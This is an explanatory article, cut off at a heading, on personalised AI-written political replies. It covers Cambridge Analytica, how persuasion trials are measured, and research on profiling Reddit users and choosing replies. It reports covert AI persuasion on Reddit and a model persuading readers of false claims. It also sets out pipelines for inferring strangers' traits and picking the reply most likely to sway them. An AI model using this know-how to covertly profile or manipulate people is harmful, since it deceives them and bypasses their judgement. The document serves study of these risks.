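# Personalised AI-written replies in political arguments: persuasion and the risk of manipulation

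## What a personalised reply is and why it causes concern

A personalised AI-written reply is a message that a language model writes to change a particular reader's mind, using information about that reader or their community as well as the message it is answering. Research on such replies grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave the public software that could argue fluently about politics. Researchers study these replies because they worry that campaigns and governments might use them to shift opinion cheaply and without being noticed, and that the information people leave online might make this easier.

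### One post, two replies

Suppose a woman writes on a town forum that the council should not turn the car park behind the library into a garden, because shoppers will drive somewhere else. A neighbour who wants the garden pastes her post into a language model and asks for a reply that might change her mind. The reply addresses her concern about shoppers. It agrees that the shops need visitors, suggests that people who sit in a garden may stay longer in town, and proposes closing the car park for one summer as a trial.

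The neighbour then tries again and adds a profile pieced together from her older posts: about sixty, votes centre-right, complains about council spending, grows vegetables. The new reply opens by comparing the cost of resurfacing the car park with the cost of turf. It then proposes that volunteers look after the beds so the council doesn't have to hire anyone, and mentions the shoppers only in its last lines.

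The model's first answer is a generic reply, written from the post alone. Its second is a personalised reply, written from the same post and the profile. The personalised reply may contain nothing false, and the woman could not tell from the text that the model had used a profile.

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the text so far. According to Jones and Bergen's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), many models are trained on hundreds of billions of words or more. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output a given input produces. A prompt is the text that someone gives the finished model, including an instruction, the post to answer, and anything else that might help. The neighbour's profile added a few lines to the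 prompt and did not change the weights.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. The developer, or someone else with access, trains the finished model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used both methods in experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. For some participants, they added the person's starting opinion and stated reasons for it to the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on 9,270 conversations that had proved highly persuasive, about half of which included personal information. Anyone who can type can write a prompt, but fine-tuning requires a stock of examples and a model that its owner allows others to retrain.

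### Person, message and community

A writer can tailor a reply to the reader's age, sex, education, party, personality and moral outlook, whether the reader has disclosed these traits or a model has guessed them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, call this customisation and define it as writing messages based on a receiver's personal traits and beliefs. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) relays an argument by the psychologists Teeny and Matz that tailoring to a trait helps only if the trait matters to the reader. A sixty-year-old who never thinks of herself as sixty has no particular reason to warm to a message aimed at her age group. Teeny and Matz expect tailoring to personality and moral values to work better.

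A reply can also fit what the person has just said. The woman on the forum gave the shoppers as her reason, and both replies addressed it, as any competent opponent would have. Most trials do not count this as personalisation, because the generic reply used for comparison also answers the same post or message.

Researchers do not always separate using personal information from responding to what someone says in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the reasons participants wrote down before the chat as personal information, although the same words typed during the chat would have been ordinary conversation. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists among the successes of personalisation an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them, and their belief fell by about 21%. But the model was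 arguing with each person's own stated version of the theory, so the result is at least as much evidence about the effect of paying close attention to a stated belief as about the effect of knowing who holds it. The claim that "personalisation works" can therefore refer to either effect, depending on what the experimenters varied.

A reply can also be tailored to a community. Forums have their own tone, stock arguments and idea of a fair point, and a model can imitate these without any facts about the person it answers. Noels and colleagues describe a system that matched its tone to the dominant sentiment in a social network, which increased engagement. However, people can react to a message and pass it on without changing their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a covert Reddit experiment that used three kinds of reply: one written from the post alone, one written with guessed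 traits of the post's author, and one from a model fine-tuned on comments that had already changed someone's view on that forum.

Some tailoring changes how a reply is presented but not its argument. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an older scheme in which one strategy only signals that a message is meant for this reader, in the hope of getting their attention, while another matches the content to whatever drives the reader's behaviour. "As a fellow gardener" would be a signal, and a false one from a language model, while moving the council's budget to the top would change the content. The two strategies can have quite different effects.

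### Threads, chats and advertisements

In a public thread, the model replies to something a person has chosen to post. That person's older posts are often easy to find, so a profile takes little effort to assemble. Other people read the exchange too and can correct a false claim or object to the tone. The person who posted will usually assume that a human wrote the reply.

A private chat has no bystanders. It also runs for several turns, so the system can try a different argument when one fails and ask for information it lacks. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot can therefore collect personal details as well as use them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants were paid, and a consent form had told them that they might be talking to an AI model. Someone who receives a reply from a stranger on a forum has not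 agreed to any of this and can leave after one line.

An advertisement goes to someone who has said nothing, and the sender chooses the audience from data. A generic advertisement is based only on the issue or product. Microtargeting, which means sending different political messages to different people according to data held about them, developed in advertising. The message is usually static, a single text that the recipient can read but not answer.

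Results from one setting do not necessarily hold in another. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues compared six-turn conversations with single messages and found no clear advantage for conversation. Because researchers do not yet agree on what conversation adds to static text, a finding about advertisements is only limited evidence about arguments in a thread.

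### From Cambridge Analytica to language models

Persuaders targeted particular audiences long before AI could write their messages. They could choose a newspaper or a broadcast time slot, and later the internet let them target individuals. Tailoring the writing was harder to scale because, as Argyle and colleagues explain, a person had to identify the relevant traits and then write or select a suitable message for each recipient. Researchers often used a small set of prepared texts instead, with a fixed rule for matching them to people.

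Cambridge Analytica, the brand name of a group of political consultancies called SCL, made the practice notorious. The firm closed soon after the scandal broke in 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, seized its computers and reconstructed what it had done. According to the ICO (2020), Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz, which about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, unless those friends had blocked such sharing, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people.

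Kogan used quiz answers and "likes" to model the personalities of the users and their friends. His company sold SCL the results, which eventually covered about 30 million registered voters in the United States. The two companies used names, dates of birth and locations to match these people to voter files and consumer records that SCL already held. SCL then used standard machine-learning tools to predict how partisan each person was and other attributes, and picked out clusters of similar people as possible targets for political advertising.

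The company's methods were much weaker than its reputation suggested. It claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adult Americans, which the ICO thought might be exaggerated. The regulator judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and it found internal messages in which staff also doubted them. It could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, were used in a particular campaign. It also concluded that his data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because SCL received only data on American voters. The older account, which gives the figure of 50 million users and includes the referendum, still appears in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024).

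Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine against Facebook in July 2019 for its part in the affair. The ICO investigated how the companies handled data and did not test whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. The affair is therefore good evidence that personal data was abused, but poor evidence that psychological targeting works.

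Cambridge Analytica targeted clusters of voters, and someone had to write an advertisement for each cluster. Given voters' profiles in the prompt, a language model can write a different message for each voter with no more human effort than one message for all of them. Summerfield and colleagues describe the fear that highly tailored messages could be mass-produced with hardly any human involvement, and add that models can infer political preferences from as little as a single tweet. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) groups personalised persuasion with synthetic identities and targeted influence operations, and warns that detection remains slow and costly by comparison.

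Jones and Bergen allow that language models may make little difference, either because they do not improve on the best messages people already write or because the efforts of opposing sides cancel out. So far, operators of influence campaigns have adopted AI, but it is much less certain how many people they have persuaded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list influence operations among the activities in which the use of AI is confirmed. However, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* notes that the same assessment found limited evidence of malicious actors manipulating people with AI, or of internet users sharing such material widely.

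### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" to mean influencing people through their own thinking and decision-making, in a way they could in principle resist. This includes both good and bad arguments, but not threats or coercion.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than giving them reasons they can inspect. If the reply to the woman on the forum gives honest figures for turf and tarmac, she can check them and decide for herself. The reply is manipulative if its figures are invented or it is falsely presented as coming from a worried shopkeeper on her own street. A profile can help a writer find either the true reason that matters most to a reader or a fear to exploit. Many cases fall in between, such as a reply that uses only true facts but selects them one-sidedly, and scholars dispute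 where manipulation begins.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift public opinion that hides who is behind it. The concealment defines it, so a government that runs a hundred fake accounts is running an influence operation even if every account makes sound points about a car park. A lone forum user who lies to win an argument is manipulating people but not running an influence operation.

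### Two questions

Whether AI-written replies persuade people and whether personalising them makes them more persuasive are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A researcher can test whether the garden reply persuades at all by comparing people who read it with people who read nothing on the subject. Testing whether the profile made the reply more persuasive requires comparing readers of the personalised reply with readers of a generic reply by the same model to the same post.

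*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) shows how easily the two are confused. It refers to a "consensus" on the decisive role of personalisation, citing a debate experiment that reported an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in that experiment when it had some basic facts about its opponent, and did about as well as they did when it had none. This suggests the facts helped. But the 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to humans without one, so it does not measure how much the profile added to GPT-4's persuasiveness. The design of *Successive Training Stages* has the same gap. Every persuasive model received the participant's profile, and only the control group read neutral texts written without one, so the study can show that the models persuade but not how much of the effect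 came from the profile.

The persuasive effect of an AI-written reply can be much larger than the part that personalisation adds. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement, while personalisation added 0.43 points. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) both describe the wider evidence on tailoring as mixed, and Noels and colleagues suspect that many of the weak results reflect clumsy personalisation, which better methods could overcome. If personalisation contributes only a small part of the effect, keeping personal data from campaigners would protect privacy but leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

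## How a change of mind is measured

In most trials of AI persuasion, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, and ask how far they agree with a statement such as "The council should turn the car park into a garden". A computer then assigns each person to a group at random. One group reads a message or talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and a control group does not. Everyone answers the question again, and the researchers compare the groups' answers.

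Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics and stubbornness, so a later difference between them must come from the message or from chance. The control group shows how many people would agree with the statement, or drift towards it, without any message. In an experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 43.5% of people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article after reading a version written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Of the people who had read no article, 24.4% also agreed, so only the difference of about 19 percentage points counts as persuasion.

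Some trials compare AI-written messages only with human-written ones, which shows which persuades better but not how much either persuades. Dropouts can also bias the results. If opponents of a proposal leave halfway through a chat that annoys them, the people who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have been. Most researchers ask for participants' views again within minutes of the message. Noels and colleagues found few studies that contacted participants again weeks later, but those that did generally found that part of the change had lasted.

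### Two formulas

The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

*persuasive effect = average opinion afterwards in the message group − average opinion afterwards in the control group*

If the message group ends at 58 on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Researchers usually also use participants' initial answers, either by comparing each group's average change or by adjusting for where each person started. This removes much of the noise that comes from people starting far apart, without changing the expected effect.

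The added effect of personalisation is a second subtraction, with the same model and issue in both groups:

*added effect = average opinion after personalised replies − average opinion after generic replies*

Suppose readers of the generic reply end at 58 and readers of the personalised reply at 58.4. The persuasive effects are 8 and 8.4 points, so personalisation adds 0.4 points.

It is a mistake to compare personalised and generic replies by checking whether each differs significantly from the control group. The personalised reply might just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance and the generic one just miss it, even though their effects are almost the same.

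### Points, odds and standard deviations

Researchers report effects in three units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. The simplest is the percentage point, which has two meanings. On a 0 to 100 scale, an effect of 9.4 points means the average answer moved by 9.4. It does not mean 9.4% of people switched sides, since many people may have moved slightly or a few a long way. On a yes/no question, such as whether someone signed a petition, a one-point effect is a difference of one person in every hundred.

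Other studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.667. The debate experiment mentioned earlier reported odds of persuasion 81% higher for GPT-4 with a profile than for human debaters. If the humans had a 40% chance of persuading someone, the conversion would go like this:

- New odds: 0.667 × 1.81 = 1.207
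- New chance: 1.207 / (1 + 1.207) = 0.547, or about 55%

If 40% of people would otherwise be persuaded, 81% higher odds raises that to about 55%, a gain of 15 percentage points. A reader who took "81% higher odds" to mean 81% more people persuaded would expect 72%. The gain also depends on the starting rate. The same odds ratio raises 10% to about 17%, and 90% to about 94%. Without the starting rate, readers can therefore learn little from an odds ratio about how many people changed their minds.

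The third unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 3 points is 0.15 standard deviations. In a group whose members agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same effect is 0.3 standard deviations.

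### How many people a trial needs

Small effects are hard to see because people's opinions vary so much. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real and as large as they assume, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting it means getting a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

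*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / effect²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Personalisation added 0.43 points in the large British experiments described earlier. With an assumed spread of 20 points, detecting a gain of that size takes 2 × 7.85 × 400 / 0.185, or about 34,000 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

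| Effect to detect, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | about 70 |
| 5 | about 250 |
| 2 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | about 6,300 |
| 0.43 | about 34,000 |

The top row shows the average effect of a whole conversation in the same British experiments. A trial with a few hundred people can easily show that a chatbot persuades, but is nearly useless for showing whether a profile made it more persuasive.

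With 300 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more. If personalisation truly adds 0.43 points, such a trial has about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result, barely higher than if personalisation had no effect. A significant estimate would have to be at least 3.2 points, more than seven times the true gain, and nearly a quarter of significant results would wrongly show personalisation reducing persuasion. A small trial that finds no benefit may therefore have missed a modest one, and any large benefit it finds is probably exaggerated.

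Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for each person's first answer. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment cuts the unexplained spread from 20 points to 12 and the required sample to about 12,000 people per group, which is still far more than most trials have.

### Deltas on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The person who opens a discussion, the original poster, can give a mark called a delta to a comment that changed their view, and a bot records the award in the thread. This gives researchers evidence of persuasion from arguments that people chose to have.

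Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, counted 7,254 delta-winning comments among 864,890 on social and political posts, or fewer than one in a hundred. A poster may award the delta several messages after the argument that mattered, so the researchers credited all the earlier comments the winner had made in that exchange.

A delta is public and voluntary, so a poster may withhold it out of pride, forget to give it, or award it partly out of courtesy. It is also a yes/no signal, so it can't show how much a poster's view changed. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish posters who abandon their view, revise it, or merely concede a good point, and a delta can mark any of the three. They also think deltas almost certainly understate smaller shifts. Someone who moves from 80 to 75 on a scale of agreement would count towards the average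 shift in a trial but might never think of awarding a delta.

The people who give deltas have asked to be challenged, and Freeborn and colleagues note that users of the forum select themselves for good-faith debate. A reply that persuades them may fail with someone who posted in anger and wanted support. Researchers also can't learn from deltas how a thread affects bystanders, who may far outnumber the people writing in it, or whether the poster still holds the new view a month later.

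An ordinary thread has no control group. The poster might have changed their mind without the reply, and skilled commenters may pick posters who already sound doubtful. An experimenter who randomly assigns different kinds of reply to posts can fairly compare how often each kind wins a delta, but these delta rates cannot be converted into points on an opinion scale.

### Raters, AI judges and simulated readers

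Asking people to rate how persuasive an argument is costs much less than measuring whether it changes their minds. OpenAI used ratings in a test based on r/ChangeMyView, described in the system card for its model o3-mini, which reports the model's safety tests. The company collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then scored the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, producing 3,000 evaluations.

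OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers, meaning that a randomly chosen reply from one of these models had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The evaluators rated replies to someone else's post, and the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Dönmez and Falenska's results show how far such judgements can be from the change of mind they are meant to predict. They asked crowdworkers to compare AI-written replies with human comments that had won a delta, and so had already changed the original poster's view. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers thought the AI reply was more likely to change that person's view. The poster had never seen the AI reply, so the ratings cannot show whether it would have done as well as the human comment.

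OpenAI no longer uses persuasion tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release under its main safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It had previously rated o3-mini a "medium" persuasion risk under the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new version, lists biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the three tracked categories. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reported another rewrite, prompted by a model's hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

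A language model can also do the judging, which removes the cost of human raters. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 833 political debates from a defunct website whose users had voted on who argued better. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict 60.5% of the time, about as often as a single human voter did. It was much worse at the task that matters for personalisation, which was to predict from a debate and a voter's traits which side that voter agreed with afterwards. It was right in 44% of cases, compared with 40% for crowdworkers and 33% for random guessing.

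These are old models, but predicting real changes of mind has remained difficult. Freeborn and colleagues showed unfinished r/ChangeMyView threads to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and asked whether a delta would follow. Even after the researchers rescaled the answers to improve them, both models' forecasts were slightly worse than a simple benchmark. Noels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with actual changes in people's attitudes.

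Persuasion can also be measured on simulated readers, with a language model playing the person whom the message is supposed to persuade. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested whether personalised chatbots, generic chatbots and fixed statements could encourage environmentally friendly behaviour in about 1,200 Americans. They repeated the experiment on 1,200 simulated people built from the real participants' traits and another 1,200 with invented profiles. Both simulated groups shifted significantly, while the humans barely moved. According to Noels and colleagues, the simulated readers also showed a clear benefit from personalisation that did not appear among the humans. A campaign that relied on simulated readers to choose its methods could therefore pay for personalisation that does not work on people.

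Automated tests also disagree with one another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares how nine published tests rank the same fifteen models. Average agreement among the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Most of the eight put the smallest models near the bottom, but among the five frontier models, which regulators worry about most, average agreement was zero.

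A model can score badly on a persuasion test because it declines the task. One test asks models to convince a simulated reader of a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot manipulate people, especially if someone could retrain it to stop refusing.

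### Opinions and actions

Campaigns often want people to act, which even a well-run trial of attitudes may not measure. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 17,950 responses from UK adults. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In the persuasion groups, the model tried to get the person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. The control groups discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling.

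The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and pressed the button. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus to the organisation, and those in the persuasion groups gave 8p more on average. In the second, participants in the persuasion groups were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it.

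The conversations also changed attitudes, raising support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

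These correlations rest on few data points. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The strategies' effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation to explain. And because the correlations compare kinds of conversation, not individual people, a person who comes to support a petition may still be more likely to sign it.

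Other results from the same experiments further support the separation between changing attitudes and getting signatures. Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but not the effects on signing. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already agrees with a petition has little room to move on an opinion scale but may still need prompting to sign.

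Neither experiment compared personalised with generic replies, so we don't know whether a profile that adds almost nothing to a change of opinion could still help a campaign get its supporters to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues argue that studies of personalisation need to measure behaviour directly. Their own measures covered small actions by people they had paid to stay in the conversation.

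## From posting history to tailored reply

To tailor a reply to a stranger, a program has to collect what the person has written, work out which parts matter to the argument, write one or more replies and choose one to post. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. They know a good deal about how well language models guess people's traits from their posts, but much less about whether those guesses improve a reply.

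### Collecting posts and guessing traits

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, automated both collecting a person's posts and guessing personal details from them. One language model plans the work and another fetches the posts in batches of ten. A third lists its guesses about the author from each batch, with evidence and a confidence score, and a fourth merges them into a profile and resolves contradictions. The system found an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 active Reddit users. In a test on Twitter accounts, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a human needed about an hour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a real name, searches public web pages and assembles a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, with over 90% of its facts correct.

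Models can infer personal details from clues that the writer never meant to give. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses that the person is in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers tested how well nine models could guess eight traits from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its guesses correct.

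The researchers could not ask the Reddit users who they were, so they read the profiles themselves, wrote down what they could infer, and kept only the answers they were at least fairly certain of. They also took comments only from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The 85.5% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader when the text held a usable clue. GPT-4 would probably do worse on randomly chosen Reddit users.

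Du and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on synthetic comments by invented authors whose traits are known. The table shows their results beside the older GPT-4 results. Only the two GPT-5 columns are directly comparable, because they use the same texts.

| Trait | GPT-4, real Reddit profiles | GPT-5, synthetic comments, single prompt | GPT-5, synthetic comments, four-model system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
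| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

A language model can guess a person's politics more accurately from a lot of text than from a little. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gathered comments from about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either r/Conservative or r/democrats. They removed everything those users had written in the two forums and asked GPT-4o which party each person favoured. Given one person's comments from a single forum, it scored 0.62, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Combining its most confident guesses across a person's non-political comments raised the score to 0.80. Comments about religion or economics revealed more than comments about sport or fashion. However, everyone in the test was a committed partisan, and people without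 a party would be harder to classify.

A single short post reveals very little about its author. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 posts from X (formerly Twitter) by people who had also completed a survey about themselves, so they could check the models' guesses against the survey answers. When Claude guessed gender, it was right for 69% of posts, compared with 54% for always naming the more common gender. For ideology the figures were 35% and 31%, and for the other seven traits Claude did no better than always naming the most common category. GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly refused to guess.

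Personality may be even harder to infer. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers predicted gender and age from Reddit comments more easily than personality, and that results varied between forums. This is a problem for would-be persuaders, because Teeny and Matz, the psychologists mentioned earlier, expect tailoring to personality to work better than tailoring to age.

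### How errors reach the reply

The more traits a profile includes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If GPT-5's errors on age, location and income were independent, the four-model system would get all three right for about 60% of people (0.848 × 0.897 × 0.789), and the single prompt would do so for about 42%.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real conversations with chatbots to trace such errors from profile to reply. The models often inferred lasting traits from thin evidence. They took one request for a translation to mean that the user "is learning French", and a made-up cover letter to mean that its author had five years of marketing experience. A model could likewise infer that the woman on the town forum is a fiscal conservative from one complaint about council spending.

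The models then judged 20–40% more traits to be relevant to a new request than human annotators did. In 54.6% of cases, people rated the personalised reply no better than a generic one, although language models acting as judges widely preferred it. These replies were meant to help users, not persuade them, but a persuasive system that builds profiles the same way would face the same problems. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues fixed some of the errors by having a trained classifier flag doubtful traits and a model revise them, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

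### Retrieving the posts that matter

Instead of compiling a general list of traits, a system can search someone's history for the few posts that bear on the current argument. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction*, built such a system for r/ChangeMyView. They argue that searching for older posts that resemble the new one is not enough, because the new post often leaves out the values and experiences that matter. Their system works in four steps:

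1. A language model reads the post and writes a search query about something it leaves out. For a post on health care, this might be whether the author puts personal freedom above collective benefit.
2. A search program finds the author's older posts and comments that best match the query.
3. Another language model summarises them as a short profile, with the current post in view.
4. A predictor model reads the profile, the post and one comment, and answers yes or no: would this comment change the author's mind?

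Nobody has a set of correct profiles to train such a system on. The researchers therefore had the summarising model write many profiles, checked which ones led to better predictions of the deltas people had actually given, and trained the model to prefer those. They trained the query writer similarly, to favour queries that found useful posts.

On average, each post in the test had 2.5 comments that won a delta and 35 that did not. A model that always answered "no" would be right about 93% of the time, so simple accuracy is a poor guide. The researchers used F1 instead, which combines precision, the share of the model's picks that really won a delta, with recall, the share of delta-winning comments that the model picked:

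*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Park and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 33% with no profile and 47% with their system when picking which comments won deltas. If 15 comments won deltas and the model picked 15, precision, recall and F1 would be equal, and these scores would mean five correct picks with no profile and seven with the system.

F1 also depends on the model's threshold for predicting "yes". AUC, which does not depend on that threshold, is the chance that the model scores a random delta-winning comment above a random losing one, so guessing gives 50%. The profiles raised Llama's AUC only from 65.4% to 68.3%. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, AUC fell slightly, from 64.2% to 63.0%, even though F1 rose. Much of the improvement in F1 may therefore come from a better threshold, and less from better use of information about the person.

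Llama's F1 depended a good deal on the kind of profile it received. It was 38% when the researchers reduced the retrieved posts to demographic traits, 37% when they gave the model the person's ten latest posts and comments without a summary, and 26% when they gave it the latest 500, which was worse than giving it no history. With a smaller Llama model as the predictor, training the summariser helped on moral and everyday topics but not on political ones. The most useful old posts also differed between the three predictor models. Of the five best for one model, only about one was among the five best for another. This suggests that a post may be useful partly because it suits the model, rather than because it shows what would persuade the person.

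All of these results concern predicting persuasion. The system only tried to tell which comments, already written by Reddit users, had won deltas. It did not write replies or persuade anyone itself.

### Three ways to use a profile

The simplest way to use a profile is to put it in the prompt, as the neighbour did in the car park example. This works with any capable model, and the user can change the profile for each reader. But the model determines how much each detail affects the reply, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it will treat too many as relevant.

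A developer can fine-tune a model on successful exchanges in which the writer knew something about the reader, so that it learns how to use such information. The model still needs each new reader's profile in its prompt. A developer could instead fine-tune a separate model on each reader's posting history, but would have to retrain it as the reader posted more, which Park and colleagues consider impractical at scale.

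After the writing model produces several candidate replies, a reward model scores each by how much it is likely to change the reader's mind, and the system sends the highest-scoring one. If the reward model has the reader's profile, the choice of reply can be personal even when the writing model was given only the post. For the woman on the forum, the writing model might produce one reply about shoppers, one about children and one about the cost of tarmac. A reward model with access to her complaints about council spending might then pick the one about cost.

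This method can only choose among the candidate replies, and it depends on accurate scores. AUC measures how well the scores rank candidates, and the history-based profiles improved it only a little. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how people would rate personalised replies, but the predictions correlated only modestly with the real ratings. A developer can combine all three methods, but one wrong guess about the reader could then distort both the writing model's replies and the reward model's scores.

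### Fitting a community

To fit a model to a forum instead of a person, developers usually fine-tune it on replies the forum has rewarded, as researchers did in the covert Reddit experiment. The model picks up the length, tone and kinds of argument that tend to succeed there.

What the model learns depends on which comments forum members reward. Members give deltas for persuasion, but they often upvote and share comments they already agree with. The tone-matching system mentioned earlier, from the survey by Noels and colleagues, was designed for this kind of engagement. Its developers fine-tuned small models with data from the Brexit referendum.

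The same survey covers an experiment in which language models rewrote weak arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers. People rated the new versions as more effective than the originals, but this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the political tailoring and how much from competent rewriting. Separating the two would require also testing rewrites aimed at no particular audience.

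Another approach is to profile the supposed speaker instead of the reader, so that the model can imitate a particular member and sound as if it belongs. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, tried this on discussions of the 2016 US presidential election in r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. They chose 487 users who had commented in both 2015 and 2016, removed one of a user's 2016 comments from its thread, and asked GPT-4 to write the missing comment. They gave GPT-4 the thread and the user's 2015 comments in the prompt, and did not fine-tune it.

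The researchers found it hard to tell the generated comments from real ones by eye. But when they converted the comments to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, the real and generated comments formed clearly separate clusters.

GPT-4 also tended to avoid disagreement. About 22% of the user histories from the Trump forum and 11% of those from the Clinton forum opposed the forum's candidate, yet almost none of the generated comments did. When Cirulli and colleagues gave it an invented history that was strongly hostile to the candidate, fewer than 30% of its comments were hostile, whereas an invented supportive history produced supportive comments more than half the time. These percentages depend on the accuracy of GPT-4's own labels, because it also classified the stances. No forum members read the comments, and the researchers did not measure persuasion.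 A model that tends to agree might blend in well, but someone who wants to change minds needs it to argue the other side.

### Why a profile may add little

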